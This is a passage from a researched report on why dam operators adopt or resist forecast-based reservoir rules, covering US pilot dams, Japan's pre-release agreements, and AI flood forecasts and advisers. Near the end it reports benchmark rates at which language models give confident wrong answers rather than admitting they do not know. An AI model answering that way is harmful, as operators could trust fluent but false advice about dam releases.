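Lake Mendocino had skilful forecasts, a long trial and partners who had learned each other's constraints, so it can't show which of these mattered most. Other dams had some of these advantages without the rest. The five explanations make different predictions about them:

| Explanation | Adoption should follow | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
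| Forecasts have too little value | Skilful forecasts, at dams that can release water in time | Operators may use forecasts that would clearly help, but don't |
| Blame and routine | A disaster, public pressure or a respected body's approval | Agencies adopt forecasts without any such cover |
| Binding rules | Permission, with little delay | Operators have permission and don't use it |
| Liability | Immunity or compensation | Behaviour stays the same when legal protection changes |
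| Lack of trust | Joint work by operators and forecasters | Operators trust a tool but leave it unused |

### The other American pilot dams

The Corps's research programme covers 20 dams: six in California, one in Washington State and 13 in Oregon. Lake Mendocino is the only one with a finished manual. The others had reached very different stages by 2026:

| Dam | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Lake Sonoma | Temporary permission lasting several years |
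| Prado, southern California | Some extra water stored in 2024 and 2026 |
| Seven Oaks, southern California | Pilot site with no reported gain in water |
| Oroville and New Bullards Bar | Final study complete, new manuals expected in 2027 |
| Howard Hanson, Washington | Preliminary study due in December 2026 |
| 13 Willamette Valley dams, Oregon | Work plan in progress |

Lake Sonoma's operators have worked without a new manual, but according to CW3E, forecasts have added about 19,000 acre-feet of water a year there since 2023, or 76,000 in total. Lake Mendocino, which is smaller, gained about 54,500 between 2017 and March 2026. The same Corps district and water supplier run both lakes, so Lake Sonoma's operators could draw on several years of experience at Lake Mendocino.

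Oroville Dam and New Bullards Bar Dam stand on the Feather River and its tributary, the Yuba. After floods in 1997, their operators set up a programme to share forecasts and coordinate releases. *Oroville/NBB Manual Updates Scoping Comments* (2026), by the Californian conservation group Friends of the River, notes that the agencies apparently adopted this practice in 2006 without revising either manual or publishing a deviation. If so, they have used forecasts for about 20 years under the old manuals. That would suggest that a fixed manual does not stop all forecast use, although coordinating releases is a smaller step than keeping extra water in the flood pool.

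The formal rules have been slow to change even with this experience. CW3E (2021) described both manuals as on track for completion in 2024. By April 2026, the expected date was 2027, according to the Oroville Dam Citizens Advisory Commission's *Meeting Summary* (2026). The dams' operators wanted the new rules and the regional forecasts were good, so distrust and low forecast value are unlikely causes of the delay.

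Some residents below Oroville want the Corps to make more use of forecasts. The Feather River Recovery Alliance, which they formed after the dam's spillway failed in 2017, argues that better forecasts allow safer operation. Robert Bateman, a member of both the alliance and the commission, complained that the state water department had set study limits that excluded options that might have put public safety first. A department official cautioned that forecasts still have limits and that the Corps must respect the flood storage Congress authorised. After a disaster, an agency can face criticism for using forecasts too little. Californian emergency managers faced similar criticism before the El Niño winter of 1997.

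New Bullards Bar also has a physical limitation. *New Report Outlines FIRO Benefits*, from the Association of California Water Agencies, describes a planned second spillway with gates 31.5 feet below the existing ones. Like the new spillway at Folsom, it would let operators release water earlier. The dam can't benefit fully from forecasts without it.

At Howard Hanson Dam, near Seattle, the Corps has strong reasons to be cautious. By its own preliminary estimate, the dam prevented $7.8 billion of damage during storms in December 2025 (US Army Corps of Engineers, *USACE dams reduced flood risk during December 2025 storms*, 2026), and even a tenth of that would be large. The purpose of the forecast study there is to refill the lake earlier in spring, for fish and water storage. The Corps would therefore be changing a rule that has just worked well against floods to gain a different benefit,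 and both the cost-loss rule and the blame table predict that it would be slow to do so. The final study is due in December 2028, and a new manual would come only after that (CW3E, 2025).

### Texas and smaller operators

Low forecast value seems a more convincing explanation in Texas. *Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operations in Texas: what will it take to say "yes"?* (2020), a conference presentation, reported that the approach had not spread widely in the state. It put insufficient forecast skill first among the obstacles, because forecasters have limited ability to predict the floods and droughts that matter most to operators. Many reservoirs were also designed to conserve water, and some might need more gates to release it quickly.

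The presentation also reported that operators often did not know about new forecast products or how skilful they were, and typically lacked the training to interpret uncertainty. Failure to use a forecast therefore doesn't always mean that an operator judged it worthless. For this reason, the recommendations combined better prediction with clearer communication and a search for reservoirs where current forecasts are already good enough. These were expert judgements about the state as a whole, not results of tests at individual dams.

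Smaller agencies may lack the staff to use forecast tools. OpenEI's *Supporting adoption of advanced forecast informed reservoir operations tools*, a white paper from January 2026, says that small operators of farm and town reservoirs rarely use advanced forecast tools because they lack the data and support. It proposes shared staff, simpler training and trials with partners willing to take risks. Cost and staffing don't fit neatly under any of the five explanations, but they can stop an agency from using forecasts even when the forecasts are good, the law permits their use and the agency wants to use them.

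### INFORM, a trusted tool without money

The history of INFORM, an earlier Californian tool, shows how much money can matter. INFORM (Integrated Forecast and Reservoir Management) is decision-support software for northern California's large reservoirs. It combines ensemble forecasts with a model of the rivers and dams to show how different release plans would affect water supply, floods, hydropower and habitat. Ziaja (2019), in *Role of Knowledge Networks and Boundary Organizations in Coproduction*, reconstructed its history from interviews and meeting records.

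The brothers Konstantine and Aris Georgakakos began the research in the late 1980s without involving reservoir operators. When the team applied for state and federal money in 2002, outside scientists rated the project excellent, but water management staff gave it low to moderate scores. An official at California's Department of Water Resources suspected that managers would not accept the results, and found the mathematics too complex to evaluate. The department agreed to support the project only after an expert from the Pacific Institute, a respected water research group, endorsed it. The blame explanation predicts that officials would wait for such an endorsement, but an endorsement can also give them real information about a method they can't check themselves.

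From 2003 to 2006, researchers met with staff from the department, the Corps, the Bureau of Reclamation and the River Forecast Center. The operators described working practices that weren't in any rulebook, and the researchers added them to the software. The team then spent several years running INFORM in parallel with the real reservoir operations, without acting on its recommendations. The simulated operations met the competing demands for water far better than the real ones.

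Even so, INFORM went unused for several years after its funding ended. The department was still interested but could not pay to put it into operation. A severe drought then made the spending easier to justify, and the department obtained money from a bond that voters had approved about a decade earlier. By June 2018 the department was using INFORM in the Sacramento River basin, in coordination with the Bureau of Reclamation. The money did not cover the San Joaquin basin to the south.

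Ziaja credits the relationships formed on the committee with the project's survival, because former members kept looking for money after the meetings stopped. But those relationships existed throughout the years when nobody used the tool, so they were not enough to get it used. The history also doesn't include a count of the releases that operators altered on INFORM's advice, so it is unclear how much INFORM changed dam operations after 2018. Ziaja was also connected to the project, because the official who supervised Ziaja's work until 2017 ran the state research programme that had helped fund INFORM.

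### What release records reveal

Managers' own accounts, taken alone, suggest that forecasts of more than a few days have little influence on American reservoirs. Turner and colleagues looked instead at how much water 316 dams released. Suppose a lake holds 50,000 acre-feet in the first week of March every year, and the operator releases 10,000 before dry springs but 20,000 before wet ones. Neither the date nor the lake level can explain the difference, so the operator probably had some idea of how much water was coming.

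Applying this reasoning to each week of the year, the researchers tested whether releases matched the water available that week, or matched better when they added the inflow of the following weeks, up to 30 weeks ahead. They had no record of the forecasts operators had seen, so they used the inflow that later arrived. They accepted a longer horizon only if it explained at least another tenth of the variation in releases.

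At 283 of the dams, operators seemed to look ahead in at least one week of the year. At 256, the pattern counted as significant, meaning the horizon was two weeks or more for at least three weeks in a row. Using features such as reservoir size and elevation, the researchers estimated that about 1,553 of the country's 1,927 large dams, or roughly 80 per cent, use such forecasts for part of the year.

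Yet most of the managers in Rayner and colleagues' interviews made little use of seasonal forecasts. Snow probably explains much of the difference. The longest horizons were at high dams in the West, where operators can measure the snowpack months before it melts. At Glen Canyon Dam on the Colorado River, the horizon lengthens around the start of the calendar year, when forecasters issue their first predictions of spring runoff. A manager who dismisses an El Niño outlook may still plan releases around the snowpack without thinking of this as using a forecast.

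With this method, operators can also appear to be using a forecast when they know the inflow some other way. Agate Reservoir in Oregon gets nearly all its water through a canal from other reservoirs, so its operators can know the inflow from the delivery schedule. All 316 dams were west of the Mississippi, which makes the national figure less certain. The data were also weekly, so they can't show whether operators released water before a storm or kept it when the next five days looked dry.

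Whether operators look weeks ahead seems to depend more on how useful it is than on agency culture. In the records, reservoir size relative to inflow was among the best predictors of whether they did, while neither the dam's main purpose nor the agency that supplied the data helped to predict it. If agency culture were decisive, dams run by the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation should have differed more.

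### Japan's pre-release agreements

Japan went from varying local practices to a national system in about seven months. During heavy rain in 2018, several people died in rivers that had swollen after dams released water. In a December 2019 survey reported by The Japan Times (2020), operators said that 246 of 559 dams could release water before forecast rain. Those who had difficulty doing so cited missing gates and small outlets, and one raised the problem of releasing water because of a forecast that turned out to be wrong.

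The pressure for change came from the national government. *利水ダム等における事前放流の取組について*, a 2021 account by Japan's infrastructure ministry (MLIT), describes the sequence. A council of ministries first met in November 2019 and adopted a policy on 12 December. The ministry issued guidelines in April 2020. By May, river managers, dam owners and water users had signed agreements for all 99 major river systems that contain dams, and pre-release under the agreements began in June. A year later, similar agreements covered 321 of 355 smaller systems.

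The government wanted space that belonged to other users. Japan's dams could hold about 18 billion cubic metres, but only about 30 per cent of that was for floods. Some 900 dams had no flood control role at all and stored water only for power, farms or towns. The agreements allow part of this space to catch floods:

1. The parties set a rainfall threshold for each dam and a limit on how much stored water it may release.
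2. The ministry calculates the expected rainfall from two weather models, one reaching 84 hours ahead and the other 39 hours. According to JCOLD (2022), Japan's national committee on large dams, it uses the larger estimate.
3. If the forecast exceeds the threshold, the dam's manager decides whether to begin a pre-release.
4. The manager converts the forecast rain into inflow and lowers the lake to make room for it, within the agreed limit.

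If the rain doesn't refill the lake and water users suffer a special loss as a result, the government can compensate them. It introduced this compensation for water-supply and power dams on major rivers in the 2020 financial year. From 2021 it also helped fund compensation paid by prefectures, Japan's regional governments, on smaller rivers.

Use has varied greatly from year to year. The figures for 2024 come from MLIT's *令和６年における事前放流の実施状況（総括）*, and those for 2025 from MLIT's *令和７年は、全国の延べ４１ダムで事前放流を実施！* (2026):

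| Period | Pre-releases | Space gained (million cubic metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 flood season | 122 | 136 |
| 2024 | 184 | 565 |
| 2025 | 41 | 105 |

A single typhoon in August 2024 accounted for 136 of that year's pre-releases. The ministry attributes the fall in pre-releases in 2025 to typhoons that formed close to Japan and passed without growing strong, so the drop doesn't show that operators had lost interest. Most of the spare space in 2024 came from lakes that were already low, which provided about 1,950 million cubic metres, more than three times as much as pre-releases did.

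The benefits are clearest where a dam had little or no other flood space. In July 2020, eight water-supply and power dams on the Kiso River made room for 42 million cubic metres of water, and MLIT estimates that this cut the flood flow at one town by about a fifth. At Taki Dam in August 2024, the storm filled the flood pool and forced the operators to make an emergency release. MLIT estimates that the pre-release reduced the peak outflow from 349 to 295 cubic metres per second and delayed the emergency release by about an hour.

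Midorikawa Dam is the opposite case. Its operators lowered the lake by 7.55 metres before the typhoon of August 2024 to free 4.8 million cubic metres of space. The storm then added only 2.1 million, and the lake peaked more than 3 metres below its usual flood-season level. The dam's ordinary flood pool could have held 24 million, so it would have controlled this flood without any pre-release. MLIT reports that the dam lowered the river downstream by about 23 centimetres, but the pre-release probably contributed little to that. The operators had to act before they knew how much rain would fall, so this outcome doesn't make their decision wrong.

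Power companies made pre-releases far more often than farmers. Of the 77 dams without a flood control role that made pre-releases in 2024, 64 generated electricity. The agriculture ministry's *農業用ダムによる洪水調節機能強化の取組* (2026) covers 414 farm dams with agreements, which made only 13 pre-releases in the 2024 financial year and none in 2025, when drought had left many of them low. Farmers may be more reluctant because they can't easily replace water lost in the growing season. But they also had less need for pre-releases, since their dams provided flood space another 195 times in 2024 because the lake was already low or managers had lowered it for the season.

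Japan could adopt forecasts faster than Lake Mendocino, and with less proof, because its operators use a forecast of rain as a reason to release water. If the forecast is wrong, a water user may run short and the government may pay. The new rule at Lake Mendocino lets operators keep water when the forecast is dry, so a wrong forecast may leave the lake too full when a flood arrives.

### What the American programme has cost and gained

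Talbot and Yeates both lead parts of the programme, so their comparison of $124.8 million worth of added water with $93.4 million of research spending is a self-assessment. About $118 million of the benefit came from Lake Mendocino and Lake Sonoma, and the rest from Prado.

The programme counts the 11,000 acre-feet saved at Lake Mendocino in 2020 as supplying 22,000 homes, so its price of about $500 per household equals about $1,000 per acre-foot. The statewide study by Corringham and colleagues implies a value of roughly $320 to $630 per acre-foot. At those prices, the programme's water would be worth about $40 million to $80 million, which is less than the research cost.

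The research total excludes the cost of rewriting manuals, and the benefits total excludes hydropower, avoided floods, any change in flood risk, and better weather forecasts, which help people far from any pilot dam. Later dams should cost less because much of the research won't need repeating, and dams that already have a new rule can go on saving water for years. The comparison is therefore a reasonable early account of the programme but a poor guide to whether the next dam would repay its costs.

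To choose the next dams, the Corps looks for good forecast skill, a short lead time, competing demands on the water, a problem that flexibility could solve, and partners willing to work together. It plans to combine the results of its national screening with its list of manuals that need revision. It offers an expedited study of about two years, a streamlined study of two to three years, and a full study of about four years.

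A district can revise a manual without any of these studies, though the Corps expects greater benefits with one. The selection criteria are a sensible way to help the programme succeed, but they will make its results harder to interpret. If every chosen dam has both skilful forecasts and willing partners, the programme's success can't show whether either would have been enough alone.

### Skill, permission and compensation

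Some forecast skill is necessary, but how much depends on the harm a mistake would do. Japan applies its rainfall thresholds across the country because a false alarm mainly wastes water. Keeping extra water in a flood pool requires much stronger evidence. Skill alone is not enough. Howard Hanson and the Willamette dams are in a region with some of the best rainfall forecasts in the United States, but they still have no forecast-based manual.

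Permission has been enough at the two Russian River lakes, where operators had asked for it and spent years preparing to use it. In water year 2025, they emptied flood space at Lake Mendocino five times because of forecasts. The best counterexample is Australia's Wivenhoe Dam, where the manual required engineers to use forecasts, but in January 2011 they waited for the rain to fall. One difference is that Japan's agreements and Lake Mendocino's trials gave operators a definite calculation to follow, while two Australian courts disagreed about how Wivenhoe's engineers should have calculated the predicted lake level.

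The evidence on compensation and shared responsibility is weaker. In Japan, compensation, agreements, guidelines and strong political pressure all came within months of each other, so the increase in pre-releases can't be credited to any one of them. In the United States, Talbot and Yeates report that state and local agencies now praise and defend the Corps's decisions in public. This should reduce the blame the Corps expects if something goes wrong, but nobody has measured whether it changes what operators do.

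Japan could provide much better evidence if the ministry published how often the forecast exceeded each dam's threshold, as well as how often the manager then released water. Without knowing how often forecasts exceeded the threshold, we can't tell whether 41 pre-releases mean that operators acted on every warning or ignored most of them. Researchers could also compare major rivers with smaller ones, where support for compensation began a year later. They would need to account for the agreements also coming later on the smaller rivers. A record of claims and payments would show whether water users can rely on being compensated.

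In the United States, the Corps could record the forecast, the permitted storage and the operator's reason each time an operator declines to use the flexibility in a new manual. As more manuals change, these records would show whether operators decline mainly when forecasts are weak, after a recent failure, or when they haven't worked with the forecasters before.

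## AI forecasts and AI advisers in water agencies

The same five reasons may explain why a water agency accepts or rejects AI, but they apply differently to different systems. People use "AI" for at least four things that could influence a dam:

- *Learned forecasts* predict weather or river flow from patterns in past data instead of from physical equations.
- *Learned release recommendations* propose how much water to let out.
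- *Language-model advisers* read data and documents, compare options and explain them in ordinary language.
- *Automatic gate control* moves the gates without waiting for a person to decide.

By late 2026, machine-learning weather forecasts are in routine use, and some American dam operators are testing machine-learning forecasts of reservoir inflow. Dispatchers in the Chinese city of Ningbo use software that uses an AI model to help recommend water releases. Language models have helped predict floods in research tests. In all these cases, a person still decides how to operate the gates.

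### Learned river forecasts

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body, already runs a machine-learning weather model as a full operational service. *AIFL* (Taccari, Tazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a river model by ECMWF researchers called Artificial Intelligence for Floods, a neural network that uses about six months of weather data to predict a river's daily flow over ten days. The researchers trained it first on reconstructed weather and river records from 18,588 basins between 1980 and 2019, then further on ECMWF's real forecasts from 2016 to 2019, because real forecasts contain errors that reconstructions don't.

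In tests on 2,003 basins from 2021 to 2024, AIFL's median score was 0.66 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect. This is a best case, because the model received a one-day-ahead weather forecast for every day, including the ten days it was predicting. With weather forecasts made ten days ahead, the median score fell to 0.22. On another common measure, forecasts based on weather predictions more than five days ahead were typically worse than predicting the river's average flow. Lake Mendocino needs three to five days of warning, but a dam that needed a week could gain little from this version.

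Results for floods depend on how the researchers define one. They can compare the model's prediction with the highest flows in its own simulated history, which corrects for a model that always runs low. Or they can compare it with the highest flows that gauges have measured. The table shows the share of real floods that AIFL detected and the share of its alarms that were false:

| Size of flood | Detected, model's own scale | False alarms, model's own scale | Detected, measured scale | False alarms, measured scale |
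|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-year | 39% | 15% | 50% | 58% |
| 5-year | 14% | 14% | 35% | 63% |
| 10-year | 0% | 0% | 25% | 71% |
| 50-year | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

ECMWF's *AIFL* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports no false alarms for floods of any size up to the 50-year event. The detailed results support this only for 10-year and larger floods, and only on the model's own scale. AIFL also detected none of those floods, so it probably raised hardly any alarms. The research paper's conclusion says the model caught a third of 50-year floods, but the paper's own results contradict this. However, the scoring is strict, because a flood predicted one day early counts as both a miss and a false alarm, even though the warning could still help an operator.

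Taccari and colleagues argue that the model's own scale is the right one for issuing warnings. That scale is less suitable for running a dam, because an operator needs to know how much water will arrive, not just that the flow will be unusually high. The researchers warn users not to treat the predicted peaks as real flows without correcting them first.

AIFL's predicted peaks tend to be too low because training penalises the square of each error, which favours predictions near the middle of the possible outcomes. If a storm is equally likely to produce a peak of 100 or 300 cubic metres per second, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is 200, which is a third too low when the larger flood arrives. AIFL also gives only one prediction, so an operator can't count how many possible outcomes would overfill the lake, though ECMWF plans to add probabilities.

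Google's flood model, which provides public forecasts in more than 80 countries, has similar trouble with rare floods. Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, rescored its results at 5,065 gauges. The original evaluation had judged flood size on the model's own scale and counted a prediction as correct if it came within two days of the flood. Li and colleagues used measured flows and required the right day. They found that the model caught fewer than 5 per cent of 50-year floods and that only about 2 per cent of its 50-year flood alarms were correct. These figures are for floods on the current day, with no lead time.

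Google designed the system partly for rivers without gauges, where it could still be useful because the alternative may be no local forecast. The results are a poor basis for operating a dam that has its own gauges and forecasters.

### The Bureau of Reclamation's trial

The Bureau of Reclamation is testing machine-learning forecasts at its own reservoirs. It began in August 2020 with the *Streamflow Forecast Rodeo*, a public competition to predict river flows up to ten days ahead. The agency later chose HydroForecast, a model made by Upstream Tech, for a larger trial. Yachnin (2025), in *Reclamation taps AI in bid to improve water forecasts*, put the contract at $680,000.

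*Integration and Evaluation of Operational Machine Learning Hydrological Forecasts in Reclamation Regions* (Read, Frans and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. It is a conference poster by two Reclamation employees and two from the company. The forecasts cover 20 sites in 13 basins, including Folsom Lake. They give hourly flows for the next ten days and daily flows for up to a year, with a range around the central prediction. All were running by December 2025, and the partners planned to evaluate them over the next two years. The project shows that an agency is willing to test machine-learning forecasts, but not yet that they improve its decisions.

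A series of atmospheric rivers that reached the Pacific Northwest in December 2025 provided an early example. According to the poster, forecasts issued a week ahead showed inflow exceeding storage capacity at one reservoir and a serious risk of flooding downstream. Upstream Tech's *Integrating and evaluating AI forecasts for Bureau of Reclamation* (2026) says the warning allowed operators to manage spillways in advance at sites such as the Bumping and Rimrock reservoirs, but the poster doesn't describe any change in operations. A successful forecast chosen after the storm also can't show how many false alarms the model would raise in other winters.

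### Human forecasters and learned models

*The Value of Forecasters-in-the-Loop in Real-Time Flood Forecasting* (Tran, Xu and colleagues, April 2026) compares machine-learning models' forecasts with the real forecasts of the California-Nevada River Forecast Center, which predicts the inflow to Lake Mendocino. The comparison covers 50 places in California and Nevada from 2012 to 2022, with lead times from 1 to 96 hours. The center's forecasters run a physical model and adjust its output when they recognise an error or poor input data.

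The researchers gave the learned models an advantage by giving them data on the rain that actually fell, while the center had only weather forecasts, which were biased. The center's forecasts were still more accurate overall, for both ordinary flows and flood alerts, and they lost less accuracy at longer lead times. The study's abstract reports that the center did consistently better at lead times up to 96 hours, although the science magazine Eos reports that the learned models could do better at very short lead times.

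This is strong evidence against replacing the center with the models in the study. But the study compares human forecasters using a physical model against a learned model alone, so we can't tell from it how much of the difference came from the humans. It also doesn't test what forecasters could do with a learned model to adjust.

*Knowledge‐Guided Machine Learning for Operational Flood Forecasting* reached a different result when it compared official National Weather Service forecasts with a learned model that corrects itself using the latest river measurements. The human forecasters were more accurate for the first 12 to 18 hours, and the learned model was significantly better after that. The two studies used different models, so neither result holds for learned forecasts in general. An agency needs to know how a particular model performs on its own river at the lead time its dam requires.

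### Software that recommends releases

Ningbo, a coastal city in eastern China, has limited water supplies but must also keep reservoir space free for heavy storms. Its dispatching software covers 16 medium and large flood-control reservoirs. According to *Chinese cities turn to AI forecasts, smart radar networks* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the software uses rainfall forecasts and current water levels to update its advice every five minutes. It recommends how much water to release, calculates how much the reservoirs can store later, and estimates how much space will remain when the flood peaks. Human dispatchers then adjust the releases.

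The AI model mainly makes the calculation faster. Simulating one flood-control plan for the city's main river basin used to take five to ten minutes and now takes five to ten seconds. The software could therefore try 30 to 60 plans between updates instead of one at most, which gives dispatchers many more options to compare. But faster simulation doesn't improve the rainfall forecast, and if the forecast is wrong, every plan may be wrong in the same way.

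The report describes the software but gives no figures for floods avoided, water saved, or how often dispatchers follow the advice. The example shows that a city has put AI-assisted release advice into its control room, but it is weak evidence that the advice is good.

Language models have a more limited role so far. *Community HydroAgent* (2026) describes a research system that uses them to imitate an experienced forecaster's judgement. When a flood begins, the system compares the rain, soil wetness and river conditions with those of similar past floods and estimates likely ranges for the peak and total volume. It uses these ranges to choose settings for a conventional river model, which makes the forecast. A human reviews the result before anyone issues a warning.

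In tests on the South Yamhill River in Oregon, the observed peaks and volumes fell within the estimated ranges, and the forecasts improved for several floods. The first result means little unless the ranges were narrow, since a wide enough range would include almost any flood. Comparing a new flood with old ones is least reliable when the new flood is larger than any on record. The system predicts floods but does not recommend releases, so the tests don't show how its forecasts would affect decisions at the dam.

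### Forecast value and the problem of fair tests

Learned models could weaken the argument that forecasts have too little value, because a more accurate forecast or an extra day of warning would let operators safely keep more water behind a dam. But learned models make the improvement harder to prove, especially for large floods.

Researchers may test an AI model on floods it has already learned from. Engineers tested the Lake Mendocino rules on storms from 1985 to 2017, and AIFL's training data cover 1980 to 2019. If the engineers repeated their tests with AIFL, all of those storms would fall within its training period. A large neural network can learn details of individual storms, which a rule with three curves and two triggers can't do. A language model may also have read accounts of a famous flood, including what operators should have done. A fair test would require a model trained without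 data from the test years.

Taccari and colleagues avoided this problem by testing AIFL only on later years, but that left less than four years of data. A particular dam has only about a 4 per cent chance of experiencing a 100-year flood in four years. Researchers can combine results from thousands of rivers, as they did for AIFL and Google's model, but a good average does not guarantee good performance at any one dam.

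Frequent updates create another difficulty, because a new version of a model can do worse in some basins even when its overall score holds steady or improves. When Taccari and colleagues retrained AIFL from different random starting points, its median score ranged only from 0.660 to 0.674, but scores for individual basins varied more, with a typical standard deviation of about 0.05. The second stage of training, on real weather forecasts, noticeably improved about 18 per cent of the basins and noticeably worsened about 23 per cent. The average score still rose because some of the worst basins improved greatly.

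An agency that has tested one version of a model therefore can't assume that the next will be as good at its own dam, even if the developer reports better results worldwide. Physical models change too, and forecasters respond by producing new hindcasts. They could do the same for a learned model if they can get the new version before it goes into use and have enough suitable years to test it on. The Corps takes about four years to complete a full study of forecast-based operation, and a developer could replace its model several times in that period.

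### Blame for following or overriding the software

A new AI system exposes managers to the same extra blame as any other new method. Corps approval could reduce that blame, but managers may no longer be able to rely on it if the developer later changes the approved model.

AI advice also creates a new risk for an operator who rejects it. A system that advises every five minutes makes 288 recommendations a day. After a flood, investigators could compare each one with what the operator did, and an operator who overrode good advice would find it hard to explain why. That risk could lead operators to follow advice they believe is wrong.

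Suppose that harm after following the software brings 5 units of blame, because the agency approved the software, while harm after overriding it brings 20. Let *q* be the chance that the advice is wrong, and assume that harm occurs whenever the operator makes the wrong choice. The expected blame is then:

- 5*q* for following the advice
- 20 × (1 − *q*) for overriding it

Overriding the advice lowers the operator's expected blame only if *q* is above 80 per cent. An operator who thought the advice was 70 per cent likely to be wrong would still have a personal reason to follow it. If the two amounts of blame were reversed, the operator would follow the advice only if it was less than 20 per cent likely to be wrong.

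These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones at a dam. But they show that fear of blame could lead people to rely on AI too much as well as too little, depending on what the agency treats as normal practice. Keeping a person in charge of the gates doesn't remove this problem, since that person may have more to lose by rejecting the software's advice than by following it.

### Operating rules and the source of the forecast

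AI does little to change the obstacle of a fixed rule curve, which binds operators however accurate a learned forecast is.

A manual that allows forecasts may also specify their source. The rules at Lake Mendocino and Folsom both rely on National Weather Service forecasts. A private company's forecast might inform an operator's judgement there, but it would not replace the official one. An agency that wanted to use a different model's forecasts in such a rule would probably need to change the manual or persuade the Weather Service to adopt that model.

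If the Weather Service itself adopted a learned model, an operating rule could come to rely on AI forecasts without any change to its wording. That would be easier than revising a manual, but it could alter the safety margin. Folsom's operators plan for an inflow that the ensemble gives a 75 per cent chance of not being exceeded. If a learned ensemble's range were too narrow, that value would be too low, and operators would leave too little room for a flood. The Corps would need to reassess the percentage when the model changed.

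### European rules for high-risk AI

The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements, including for accuracy and human oversight, for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These include safety components used to manage the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

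The Act doesn't list dams by name. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) defines water supply as drinking water and waste water, but it includes generation in electricity supply, so a hydropower dam could qualify. The operator must also be a "critical entity", an organisation that a member state has designated as essential under a separate law, and the AI must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. Software that only provides information or improves efficiency doesn't count.

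The table shows how these tests apply to several systems. The first two are the Commission's examples, and the rest are inferences from the draft. The operator is assumed to be a critical entity wherever that matters.

| System | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| Predicts sewage overflows that affect drinking water | High-risk |
| Warns a power grid's control centre of a possible outage, as one of several precautions | Not high-risk |
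| Recommends releases to save water at a drinking-water reservoir | Probably not high-risk |
| Stops a hydropower dam's gates if they move abnormally | Probably high-risk |
| Recommends flood releases at a dam that supplies neither drinking water nor power | Probably outside the list |

The last case is odd because bad advice at a flood-control dam could endanger far more people than a fault in a small water system. It arises because the list is based on essential supplies, which do not include flood protection.

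Flood advice at a drinking-water or hydropower dam is harder to classify. The draft focuses on protecting infrastructure, but a flood release may be meant to protect a town downstream. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), describes a safety function more broadly, as preventing or reducing risks to the health and safety of people or property, which seems to cover flood advice. The grid example suggests the opposite, because a dam operator could likewise treat AI advice as one precaution among several.

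The Commission says that human involvement doesn't change whether a system's purpose is on the high-risk list. A system on the list can avoid the high-risk classification if it performs only a minor preparatory task, but making a specific recommendation goes beyond that.

The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a high-risk system already in use before December 2027 is exempt unless its design changes significantly, so a private water company could lose its exemption through a major update. Public authorities, including public water agencies, must make their older systems comply by August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

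### Who pays when the software is defective

As in the Wivenhoe case, a court would ask what the dam's manual required of the operator, but with AI, the company that made the software could also be sued.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes this easier. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a person injured by a defect can claim compensation without proving that the developer was careless (Product Law Perspective, 2026). It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December, and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports uneven progress.

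Older software remains under the previous rules, but a substantial modification or update can bring it under the new ones, as Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out. A company that retrains its river model every few months may therefore make an older product subject to the new rules.

An AI adviser that misreads a gauge might recommend releasing too little water from a reservoir and contribute to a flood. Residents might then have a claim against the developer if the error was a defect. A wrong forecast would be harder to classify, because even with an excellent model, a storm will follow about one in ten forecasts of a 10 per cent chance. A record of how well the model's probabilities matched past outcomes would help a court tell a defective model from an unlucky prediction.

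The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) doesn't remove the dam operator's own liability, and it leaves room for claims under national law on other grounds, such as breach of contract. An agency may be somewhat reassured to have another party share the cost. But the developer may try to reduce its own risk by warning operators to check every recommendation, which they couldn't realistically do if the advice changed every five minutes.

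These rules apply in the European Union and do not affect the Corps's immunity from negligence claims in the United States. European agencies may fear liability less, because a developer might share the cost, or more, because operators would now have to justify their decision whether they follow or reject the software's advice.

### Trusting an adviser that explains itself

A language-model adviser could help operators who can't tell how accurate a forecast is, or who think a tool ignores how their dam works. It could show how past forecasts performed, answer questions about a recommendation, and account for problems an operator describes in plain words, such as a faulty gate.

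Some older evidence suggests that explanations can help make a machine-learning forecast acceptable. Fleming (2021) describes a water supply forecasting system for a US agriculture agency that combined several learning methods. The system showed which snow and weather measurements the methods relied on most and graphed how each affected the forecast. Staff could then relate the result to known physical processes and explain it to clients. Live tests in 2020 helped persuade the researchers that the system met the agency's requirements.

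Those explanations came from the forecasting method. A language model can also produce a clear explanation for a wrong answer, and a fluent answer may raise an operator's trust without justifying it. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis has measured a related problem with AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge, not water management. Of the questions each model failed to answer correctly, the firm counted how many the model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer.

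Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than admitting it doesn't know, on the questions it fails to answer correctly. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026), the firm reported rates of 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it reported 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. If a model answered 70 out of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59 per cent would mean about 18 wrong answers and 12 admissions that it didn't know, while a rate of 4 per cent would mean about one wrong answer.

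Because the models differ so much, an agency's choice of model matters, and the most knowledgeable model may not be the safest adviser. A model given the dam's manual and current gauge readings would probably guess less than one answering from memory, but these tests don't show how much less. An agency could measure this by asking questions about its own dam, including some that the available records can't answer, such as the flow at a gauge that has stopped working.

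## Staged deployment of AI advisers

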